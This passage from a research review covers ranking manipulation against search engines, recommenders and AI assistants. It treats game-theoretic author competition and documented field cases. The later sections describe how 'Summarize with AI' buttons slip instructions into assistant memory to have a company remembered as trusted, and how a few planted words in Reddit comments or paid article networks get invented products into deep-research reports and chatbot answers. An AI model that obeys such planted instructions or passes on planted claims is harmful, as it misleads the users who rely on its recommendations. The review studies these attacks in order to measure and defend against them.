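A platform could certify some pairs and leave the rest uncertified, which would also give a minimum Kendall's tau. In the four-item example, only A–B and B–C are uncertain, and they cannot both reverse, because that would put C above A, reversing a certified pair. At most one of the six pairs can therefore reverse, so tau is at least 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Within the top three, it is at least 0.33. The platform could accurately tell sellers which pairs are protected, but the uncertain pairs might be the ones they care about most.

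Smoothing could also certify the average tau directly. An edit that affects at most 25% of random copies can lower the average tau by at most 0.5, a quarter of its full range. If the lists from random copies have an average tau of 0.80 against a reference list, such an edit can't push that average below 0.30. This bound would describe what visitors see only if the platform showed each of them a list from one random copy. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), which deals with explanations of model decisions, shows that under certain assumptions, making two lists of numbers more similar in direction raises their expected tau. That helps with training but doesn't guarantee a minimum tau.

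Treating near-equal items as ties may be the most practical option. A shop could group products with similar scores and show each group in random order. In the example, A, B and C would form one group and D another. C's seller would then gain nothing by raising C's score just above B's, because their order would be random.

Attackers would still have a reason to push a product into a higher group. Suppose the shop treats neighbours within 0.05 of each other as tied. D's seller could raise its score to 0.45, which is still 0.10 below C, so D would stay in the lower group. The gap between groups has to exceed the effect of an edit plus the width of a tie. However, a tie width of 0.05 would not group A, B and C, because the gaps between them are 0.20 and 0.15. A width of 0.20 would group them, but the gap above D would then have to exceed 0.45, and it is only 0.35. Wide ties also put good products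 below slightly worse ones about half the time, so the protection would give shoppers a less accurate list.

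## Ranking as a contest among authors: game theory and competitions

Nearly all the attacks described so far change one document while its rivals stay the same. On the web, a seller whose page drops in the ranking can rewrite it too, so a ranking rule also affects what authors write next. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) argue that the consequences go well beyond the need to fight spam.

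### When ranking by relevance leaves searchers with nothing

The probability ranking principle, the standard rule in search, sorts documents by their probability of relevance. It gives users the best possible list if the documents stay fixed, all users value the same things, and the relevance of one document doesn't depend on the others. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) asked what happens when authors choose their content with the rule in mind. In their game, each author writes about one topic or two, and only the author ranked first earns anything from a search, an amount equal to the page's value to the searcher.

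Suppose two authors compete for searches about photography, of which 70% concern cameras and 30% tripods. A page devoted to the right topic is worth 1 to the searcher. A page that covers both topics is worth 0.9, because the searcher has to pick out the relevant half. The table compares two ranking rules. The first puts the more relevant page on top and breaks ties with a coin toss. The second is randomised and works the same way, except that on a camera search it puts a combined page above a camera page 30% of the time. The figures are average payoffs per search.

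| The two pages | Relevance: each author | Relevance: total | Randomised: each author | Randomised: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, cameras | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Cameras, tripods | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Cameras, both topics | 0.70, 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Both topics, both topics | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.90 |

Under relevance ranking, an author earns the most by writing about cameras, whatever the rival writes. An author who writes about tripods earns 0.30 and could earn 0.35 by switching to cameras. Both authors therefore write about cameras, and people looking for tripods find nothing. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no author can gain by being the only one to change.

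Under the randomised rule, an author facing a camera page does better with a combined page (0.46) than with a second camera page (0.35). An author facing a combined page does better with a camera page, so they end up with one of each, and the total rises from 0.70 to 0.95. In another equilibrium, both authors choose between the two kinds of page at random, and the total is still 0.90.

If the camera page and the combined page could never change, relevance ranking would do slightly better than the randomised rule, at 0.97 against 0.95. But under relevance ranking the author of the combined page would earn only 0.27 and would switch to cameras. The randomised rule does slightly worse on today's documents but leads to a better set of documents.

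Ben Basat and colleagues prove that some randomised rule beats relevance ranking when a combined page, which covers two topics, is worth c > ½ and the main topic's share of searches is at least ⅔ and below 2c/(1 + c), which is 0.95 when c is 0.9. The result depends on combined pages. If every page covers one topic and the two authors write equally well, the best possible total is at most 1.5 times the total in the worst equilibrium under relevance ranking, and no other rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

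Differences in skill are another reason to randomise. Suppose two topics count equally, and the first author could write a camera page of quality 1.00 or a tripod page of quality 0.99. The second could write a camera page of quality 0.98 but knows almost nothing about tripods. If pages are ranked by quality, the first author comes top on either topic, so she picks cameras. The second author's work then goes unseen, and the total is about 1.00, although 1.97 was possible. If the ranker instead tosses a coin between pages of similar quality, the first author can expect only 0.50 from cameras, so she moves to tripods and the total rises to 1.97. For two authors, a rule of this kind lowers the worst-case ratio from 2 to 1.683. The previous section considered showing near-equal items in random order as protection against small score changes, but doing so can also widen the range of what authors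 write.

The model leaves out deception, because it assumes an author gains exactly what the reader gains. All the harm in the model comes from pages that nobody writes. The model's ranker also knows the quality of every page, whereas a real ranker has to estimate it from text the author controls. A rule that sometimes puts a weaker page first would presumably also give misleading pages more chances.

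### Whether the authors ever stop rewriting

Relevance ranking has the advantage of stability. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) shows that authors who keep making changes that improve their own payoff will reach an equilibrium under relevance ranking, but may never do so under other rules. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) finds that equilibrium is less assured when authors compete for several queries at once.

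Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, studied rankers that avoid showing near-duplicates. One standard method, xQuAD, fills the list from the top and gives each remaining document d the score

λ · E[s(d, a)] + (1 − λ) · E[s(d, a) · Π(1 − s(d′, a))].

Here s(d, a) is the document's relevance to aspect a of the query, E is the average over the aspects searchers may have in mind, and the product runs over the documents d′ already placed. The second term is small for aspects that higher documents already cover.

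For example, suppose half the people who search for "iphone" care about price and half about colour. The top page scores 0.9 on price and 0.1 on colour, and λ is 0.5. An exact copy of that page scores 0.295 for second place, while a page with the opposite strengths scores 0.455, so copying the leader is no longer as effective.

Reinman and colleagues find a trade-off between diversity and stability. Neither xQuAD nor the other standard diversification method they examined always leads to an equilibrium, so authors may keep rewriting their documents indefinitely. In their model, authors know the ranking function and make only edits that don't lower quality, so this can happen without spam. They also construct diversified ranking rules that do guarantee an equilibrium.

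### Students competing for first place

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran a contest among 52 students on a search course to see how people behave in practice. The contest lasted eight rounds and used 31 queries, mostly about products and services. Each student wrote documents for three queries, usually competing against four others on each. The documents were plain text of at most 150 words, and high rankings earned credit towards the exam.

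The students didn't know how the ranker worked, but from the second round on they saw the previous ranking and everyone's texts. The ranker was LambdaMART, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It used 25 features of the text, such as how often the query words appeared. Exact copies went to the bottom, and texts that human judges marked as stuffed with keywords could lose a place.

The winner changed often. No student won more than 11 of a possible 24 matches, and most held first place for at most three rounds in a row. The losers imitated the winners; texts that lost at least four times before winning had become more like earlier winners in their share of query words, variety of vocabulary and use of common words such as "the".

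This pattern was regular enough to predict results. When the previous winner lost, a program that used only the changes in the texts, and not the ranking formula, picked the new winner about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess.

Raifer and colleagues also explain why copying makes sense for an author who knows nothing about the ranker. In a simple case, texts differ in one respect, such as how often they repeat the query, and lie on a line from 0 to 1. The author assumes that the score rises to a single peak and then falls. If a text at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the peak must lie to the right of 0.3. Moving left would only lower the score, so the loser moves towards the winner, while the winner has no reason to move. The students behaved as if there were a single peak, even though the real ranker's scores did not have one.

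The texts became less relevant over the eight rounds, and the quality of the rankings fell. The organisers probably caused part of this decline. From the second round, they rewarded texts that differed from a relevant example they had supplied, and some students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. Keyword stuffing increased after the fifth round, when the organisers raised the reward for first place. Even so, 87% of all the texts were judged relevant by at least three of five judges.

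### How much the order changed between rounds

*Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* reused these texts to compare rankers. It mainly measures the share of author pairs whose order reverses from one round to the next, but also records how often first place changes. RankSVM, the simpler ranker in the table, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

| Measure | LambdaMART | RankSVM |
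|---|---|---|
| Pairs reversed between rounds | 34.3% | 26.4% |
| First place changed | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| nDCG, top five | 0.837 | 0.854 |

The simpler ranker was more stable and no less accurate. The paper explains this with the RankSVM score, w·d, where d lists the document's features and w the weights. If an edit changes the features by v, the score changes by at most ‖w‖ · ‖v‖. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, shortens w and so lowers this limit. The paper conjectures that any ranker's rankings become less stable as its learned function depends more on the particular training sample.

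The limit alone doesn't establish this, because halving every weight halves the effect of an edit but also halves the gaps between documents, so every order stays the same. Regularisation must therefore help by changing the balance between the weights. The experiments are better support. Across 71 versions of RankSVM, the length of w and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.89. For LambdaMART, the correlation between model size and the share of reversed pairs was 0.67.

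The comparison between the two rankers is less reliable, because the students had written their texts to rank well under a version of LambdaMART. RankSVM may have looked more stable because the edits were aimed at a different ranker. A separate contest for each ranker would settle this. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) applies the same approach to neural rankers, including the check on first place.

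### Language models as authors

Repeating a student contest for every new ranker is impractical, so researchers have begun to use language models as authors. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for this purpose. In each contest, four or five copies of a small model were given different personas, such as a student or a professional editor, and competed on 30 queries for 30 rounds. They saw earlier rankings before rewriting their documents.

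The models' texts became more alike than those in a contest among students, and the choice of model affected the outcome more than the choice of ranker. However, a single model wrote all the texts in each contest, and two copies of a model probably write more alike than two students do, so variety might fall less on a web where authors use several models.

Imitation seems to be general. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports it among people, among AI agents and in contests that mix the two. It also reports that LLM rankers favour text written by LLMs, which gives authors another reason to use LLMs. *RLRF* (2025) trains the author model on the ranker's responses. The trained models beat models that were only prompted, so contests with prompted models may understate what a determined seller could do.

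### When every seller rewrites at once

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, measured how the benefit of rewriting changes as more sellers do it. They applied nine rewriting methods to over 16,000 documents in six fields, from shop products to news. An LLM then used a set of documents to answer a query, and they recorded how early it cited each document.

Most methods did little even when only one seller used them. With GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, only three of 54 combinations of method and field produced a statistically significant gain. The largest was 0.36 places, for shop products with an added summary for LLM readers. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and all of them lowered the average position of shop products. By contrast, listing a product first in GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised it by 2.77 places.

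Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of sellers using the two best methods from one to all ten. The gain per seller fell steadily towards zero. In a complete ranking, the average gain must be zero when all ten use them, because the ten positions always add up to 55. The steady decline would also be expected if sellers who rewrite overtake all those who don't and keep their order among themselves. Each would then gain an average of 4.5 places when only one rewrites, 2.5 when five do and none when all ten do.

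A seller may still have to rewrite to avoid falling behind. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier work on prompt injection that found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by attacking but all are worse off when everyone does. Honest rewriting needn't leave everyone worse off. If ten sellers add accurate dimensions to their product pages, none moves up the ranking, but every shopper gets better information. *C-SEO Bench* measures only positions, so it would record no benefit.

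### Improvement or manipulation

Research on competing authors mostly concerns "white-hat" edits, which Mordo and colleagues define as legitimate changes that don't hurt the content or the search system. On this view, a good ranker should reward an edit that makes a page more useful. Most attack studies instead count any rise in rank as a successful attack, because the attacker chose the edit for its effect on the ranker. On the strictest version of the attack view, every rise unrelated to usefulness is harmful, even if the new text is true and well written.

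The same edit can be classed as legitimate or as manipulation. *C-SEO Bench* treats adding statistics, quotations and citations as white-hat methods, while GEO-Bench tests these edits as ways to manipulate a ranker. Puerto and colleagues call their methods ethical because authors change only documents they own. That test is too weak, since a seller who invents an award on her own page would pass it.

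A better test compares usefulness before and after the edit. Suppose page A has a usefulness of 7 and ranks above page B, which has a usefulness of 5. The owner of page B then rewrites page B.

| B's usefulness after the edit | B stays below A | B moves above A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (only the wording changed) | Correct | Failure |
| 6 (clearer, but still worse than A) | Correct | Failure, although the edit was honest |
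| 8 (now better than A) | Failure | Correct |

Order stability wrongly counts B's deserved rise in the last row as a fault. A ranker that sorted pages by the age of the website would be perfectly stable but useless. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* partly allows for this by giving less weight to reversals that follow large edits. A reversal has a weight of 0.8 if the two authors' edits have a combined size of 0.25, but only 0.2 if the combined size is 4. However, an edit's size is a poor guide to its merit, since correcting one wrong price is a small edit and padding a page with keywords can be a large one. The paper leaves the effect on relevance to future work.

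Copying is harder to judge. A close copy of the winning page is about as useful as the original, so comparing the two pages reveals no problem if they swap places. But the searcher gets the same information twice, and the original author's page drops below a copy of her own work. Judging copying therefore requires looking at the whole list. Copying also exposes a gap in the white-hat definition, because individually harmless edits can together leave searchers with less choice.

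The two views agree on much once someone has measured usefulness, though they still differ on near ties, whose order matters to sellers but not to searchers. A ranker could also use a page's history as evidence. *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* (Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) estimated relevance partly from past changes in the collection. Its approach substantially outperformed methods not designed for ranking-motivated edits.

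### From a classroom to the web

Raifer and colleagues chose a controlled contest because cause and effect are hard to separate on the web, where pages appear and vanish, engines change their formulas, and authors edit for many reasons besides rank. In the contest, rank was the only motive, and every text and position was recorded. The results are therefore good evidence for how authors respond to a ranking they can see. The evidence for imitation is especially strong, because imitation also appeared with language models and has an explanation that doesn't depend on a particular ranker.

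The contests cannot show how common such behaviour is on the web or how much it damages search. A student had four or five rivals and got a new ranking after every round, while a site owner may have thousands of rivals and wait weeks to see the effect of an edit. The students' texts had no links, customers or reputations, and there was no penalty for inventing a fact. However, the students may have been more restrained than real spammers, because five people checked every text for keyword stuffing and the organisers had warned that low-quality texts would lose places. A search engine can't have people check billions of pages in this way.

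## Manipulation observed in working systems

Anyone looking for manipulation in a working system has to start from something visible, such as a suspicious link, an open request for fake reviews or an article a company paid for, and that starting point limits what they can find.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were misusing the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one of these buttons opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The visitor expects only a summary, but some requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so a saved instruction could affect answers weeks later. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning, although it doesn't involve training data. It is closer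 to adding clicks to a real user's history, because it can change only that user's answers.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add these buttons to a website and are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

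These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether doing so changed any recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. It also does not say how many links it reviewed, so the figures do not show how common the practice is. A direct test of whether a saved instruction changes recommendations would put the same questions to two accounts that differ only in that instruction.

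### Paid reviews on Amazon

The evidence of an effect is much better for paid reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, watched sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". In 2020, they counted about 23 active groups a day, with an average of 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. The review comes from a real customer, so Amazon marks it as a verified purchase.

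To avoid detection, sellers tell recruits to search Amazon for certain keywords and find the product from its photograph, rather than sending them a link. This may also improve the product's ranking, since Amazon would record shoppers searching for those words and then buying the product.

Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked recruiting posts more or less at random and identified about 1,500 products. Most were neither new nor badly rated. Only 94 had started recruiting within a month of appearing on Amazon, and the average rating was 4.4 stars.

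Once sellers began recruiting reviewers, new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The products' positions in searches for their keywords improved by about a third, equivalent to moving from 60th place to 40th. The gain in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but most of the gain in search position remained two months after recruiting stopped. Few studies have recorded a rise in absolute rank on a working system alongside a known attempt to manipulate it. But the sellers bought more advertising and cut prices slightly at the same time, so the reviews may not explain the whole rise.

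To isolate the effect of fake reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's deletion of an unusually large number of reviews in mid-March 2020. The 74 products whose sellers had begun recruiting reviewers around then gained hardly any reviews, so they served as a comparison group for similar products promoted at other times. Relative to this group, fake reviews lowered a product's Amazon sales rank, where a lower number means more sales, by about 31%. The paper gives the reduction as 45.5%, but its estimate is −0.375 on a logarithmic scale, and 1 − e^−0.375 is 0.31. The team did not run this test on search position, so the evidence that reviews caused a change is stronger for sales than for search position.

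The method is cheap for products with a high profit margin. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, and Amazon takes 8% of each sale. After the refund, sales tax and fees, one fake review costs the seller about $19.40. Each additional genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after about 2.4 sales. If the product cost $20 to make, this would take about eight sales. A bad review of a rival's product costs more because the attacker pays the rival's full price, and the attacker may gain less because the lost sales may go to many other sellers. This may explain why He and colleagues studied a market for promotion rather than demotion.

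After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. That share passed 20% two months after recruiting ended for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when it began. He and colleagues conclude that sellers mostly used fake reviews to sell poor products rather than to help good new ones get started. Some buyers may have given one star to correct a rating they thought was inflated, but that also suggests they felt misled.

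Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. The median delay before deletion was 53 days and the average was over 100, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so the sellers had time to profit before Amazon acted. Outsiders can't see the reviews that Amazon blocks before publication, so the study can't show what share of attempts failed.

### Pages planted for chatbots

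BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily one page could change an AI answer. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that he had published an article on his own little-visited website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the invented ranking. A second page, about police officers who hula-hoop while directing traffic, was still affecting answers when his interviewer searched for it during their conversation.

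A reporter at Business Insider then tried to replace Germain as champion and failed. Germain suspects that his own BBC article helped him, because it repeated the claim while calling it false. According to Gizmodo, Google and ChatGPT later stopped naming him. The change could be a general improvement or a correction for one embarrassing question.

Nobody else had written about these subjects, so Germain's pages had no competition. His test shows that the systems would accept an unsupported claim from a single page, but not that a page could displace established companies in a search for accounting software. The failed repeat suggests that even one existing rival can make manipulation harder.

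Attackers could use comments on popular sites to manipulate AI research agents. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that agents researching a topic often retrieve the same few Reddit threads and similar pages, however the user words the question. They simulated planted comments by altering search results before the agents saw them. When a search returned the altered text, adding as few as 13 words to one page got an invented product or business into 38% to 51% of reports.

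Zhang and colleagues ran this attack only on open-source agents, because testing OpenAI's or Google's would have meant publishing false claims on the live web, which they considered unethical. After news coverage of their work, several online communities reported that they were already being targeted, and changed their moderation. These reports are evidence of attempts, but not of how many succeeded.

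### A network of paid articles

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, found a much larger operation by paying a GEO firm for two articles about a company they had invented and noting which accounts published them. They then searched for the other clients these accounts promoted, which led them to more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

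This led to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them and classed 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers, so the articles can't have depended on a loyal readership. Between 2024 and 2025, ranked lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% to 57% of the promotions on the main Bilibili accounts.

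The network's exact size is uncertain. When a person checked 72 accounts, the rule correctly accepted 60 of 65 network accounts, but it also accepted 5 of the 7 ordinary ones.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants questions that the network's articles seemed designed to answer, such as which road bikes are best. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages the assistants cited. Adding likely copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that named the client raised it to 20%, though the 20% figure includes genuine coverage. These shares apply to questions the network targets, not to AI search as a whole.

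A second set of 14 questions measured how often answers named the client and the leading brand in its category. The table gives results for five of the assistants.

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | With likely copies | With all pages naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
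| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin cited the network most but named its clients less often than Gemini or 360 AI Search. Across the eight assistants with usable results, answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand 68%. Clients that had published more articles were not named more often, either here or in a separate test of 40 other clients. Some clients are also well known for other reasons. The results therefore show that assistants read the network's articles, but not how much the articles changed their recommendations. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures come from older models, so current versions may behave differently.

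Influence is clearer when a system repeats an unusual phrase. The network's accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand, and many called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion, so the same claim can fail on a system that takes its source into account.

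In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure optimised writing more widely by running a trained detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. The detector flagged 8.9% of all the pages, 7.0% of those last modified in 2024, and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026.

These figures could be far too high. The detector had an F1 score of 0.944 on a test set of 602 optimised and 360 ordinary texts. F1 combines the share of optimised texts the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares were 0.944, it would have wrongly flagged about 34 ordinary texts, or 9% of them. A similar error rate on the web could account for the whole estimate.

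The rise since 2024 is harder to explain by a constant error rate, but the detector's error rate differed by 11 percentage points between ordinary texts written by AI and those written by people. If the detector flags AI writing more often, growth in AI writing could explain part of the rise. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can label live pages with certainty, and they call their figures estimates. Optimised writing also isn't necessarily deceptive.

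### Platform rules and official action

Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine as well as attempts to raise a page's rank. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and can lower a site's rank or remove it from the results. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google added the wording on AI answers on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules. That month, Google (2026) also published a guide to optimising websites for its AI features, so it does not treat all such optimisation as spam.

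Google began a spam update in June under the clarified policy. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites planted comments as one reason enforcement is difficult. A search engine can remove a site built for spam, but removing a large forum because of one comment would also remove thousands of honest discussions. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking all pages with user-written content stopped their attack but made the agents' reports worse.

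Official action has so far had limited visible effect. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case in February 2019 against a supplement company accused of buying fake Amazon reviews, but the Facebook groups were still busy in 2020. In China, a national television programme showed in March 2026 how a paid service got AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The country's internet regulator then began a campaign against misuse of AI. By September, the campaign was in its second phase, and the regulator had named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

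Tang and colleagues found that the network kept publishing but changed the kinds of articles it used. Articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% of its promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles that posed a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast. In early September, the bicycle campaign switched within days from rankings to other formats, including articles that "corrected" misleading rankings in the client's favour. The timing fits the regulator's action but doesn't prove that it caused the change.

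A filter for ranked lists would have missed many of these new articles. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at accounts instead, because the network kept reusing titles, promoting unrelated clients and posting about the same client at the same time. Assistants could also treat pages from one group as a single source, so ten coordinated articles don't count as ten independent recommendations.

### Do attackers avoid optimised attacks, or do observers miss them?

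Most of the methods seen in use are cheap and crude. Sellers refund customers in exchange for praise, marketing firms publish lists with a client at the top, and companies hide a request behind a button. None of these investigations documented a seller who used a model's gradient to choose synonyms or a surrogate recommender to design fake profiles. Researchers made the altered pictures that reordered results on JD SnapShop and Bing.

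Attackers have good reasons to prefer crude methods. A paid review can earn back its cost in a few sales, and an invented ranking can appear in an AI answer within a day. In GEO-Bench, ordinary persuasive rewriting raised products higher in the rankings than suffixes optimised with a model's weights. Optimised attacks often require testing the ranker many times, and Google's spam policy prohibits automated queries to check rankings.

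The investigators could find only manipulation that leaves an obvious trace. Microsoft suggests searching for links with words such as "remember" and "trusted source". The study by He and colleagues started from open requests for reviews, and Tang and colleagues followed client names in titles. None of these searches would have found a page with five replaced synonyms or a picture with slightly altered pixels.

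Attacks on recommenders are even harder to see, because most current recommenders learn from clicks and purchases, which, unlike reviews, are not public. The lack of public evidence for optimised fake profiles is therefore a very poor guide to how common they are. Such a lack is somewhat more informative for web pages, because anyone can compare old and new versions of a text. Crude methods probably dominate there, but nobody has searched systematically for the alternatives.

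Platforms hold records that could help answer the question:

- **Search engines** have successive copies of a page and its rank at each date. An attacker who tests synonyms on the live engine would leave a series of small edits, in which the changes that raised the rank stay and the others disappear. An attacker who tests on a substitute ranker would leave only the final edit.
- **Image search services** have the submitted pictures. An attack like the one on JD, which sends many nearly identical pictures within minutes, should stand out in a log.
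- **Shops and streaming services** have clicks, purchases, blocked accounts, and the devices and payment details that link accounts. These could show whether groups of accounts keep pairing one obscure item with the same popular ones.
- **AI companies** can check which saved instructions came from links with a request already filled in, and how many users have them.

The same records could help measure effects. A search engine could rerun stored queries without the suspected pages, and an AI company could repeat a question without the saved instruction. A recommender would have to retrain its model without the suspected accounts, which takes more computation. Comparing the lists would show how far the target had moved and whether the other items had changed order among themselves. Platforms may not want to publish details that attackers could learn from, but they could release totals or let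 outside researchers run the comparisons under supervision.
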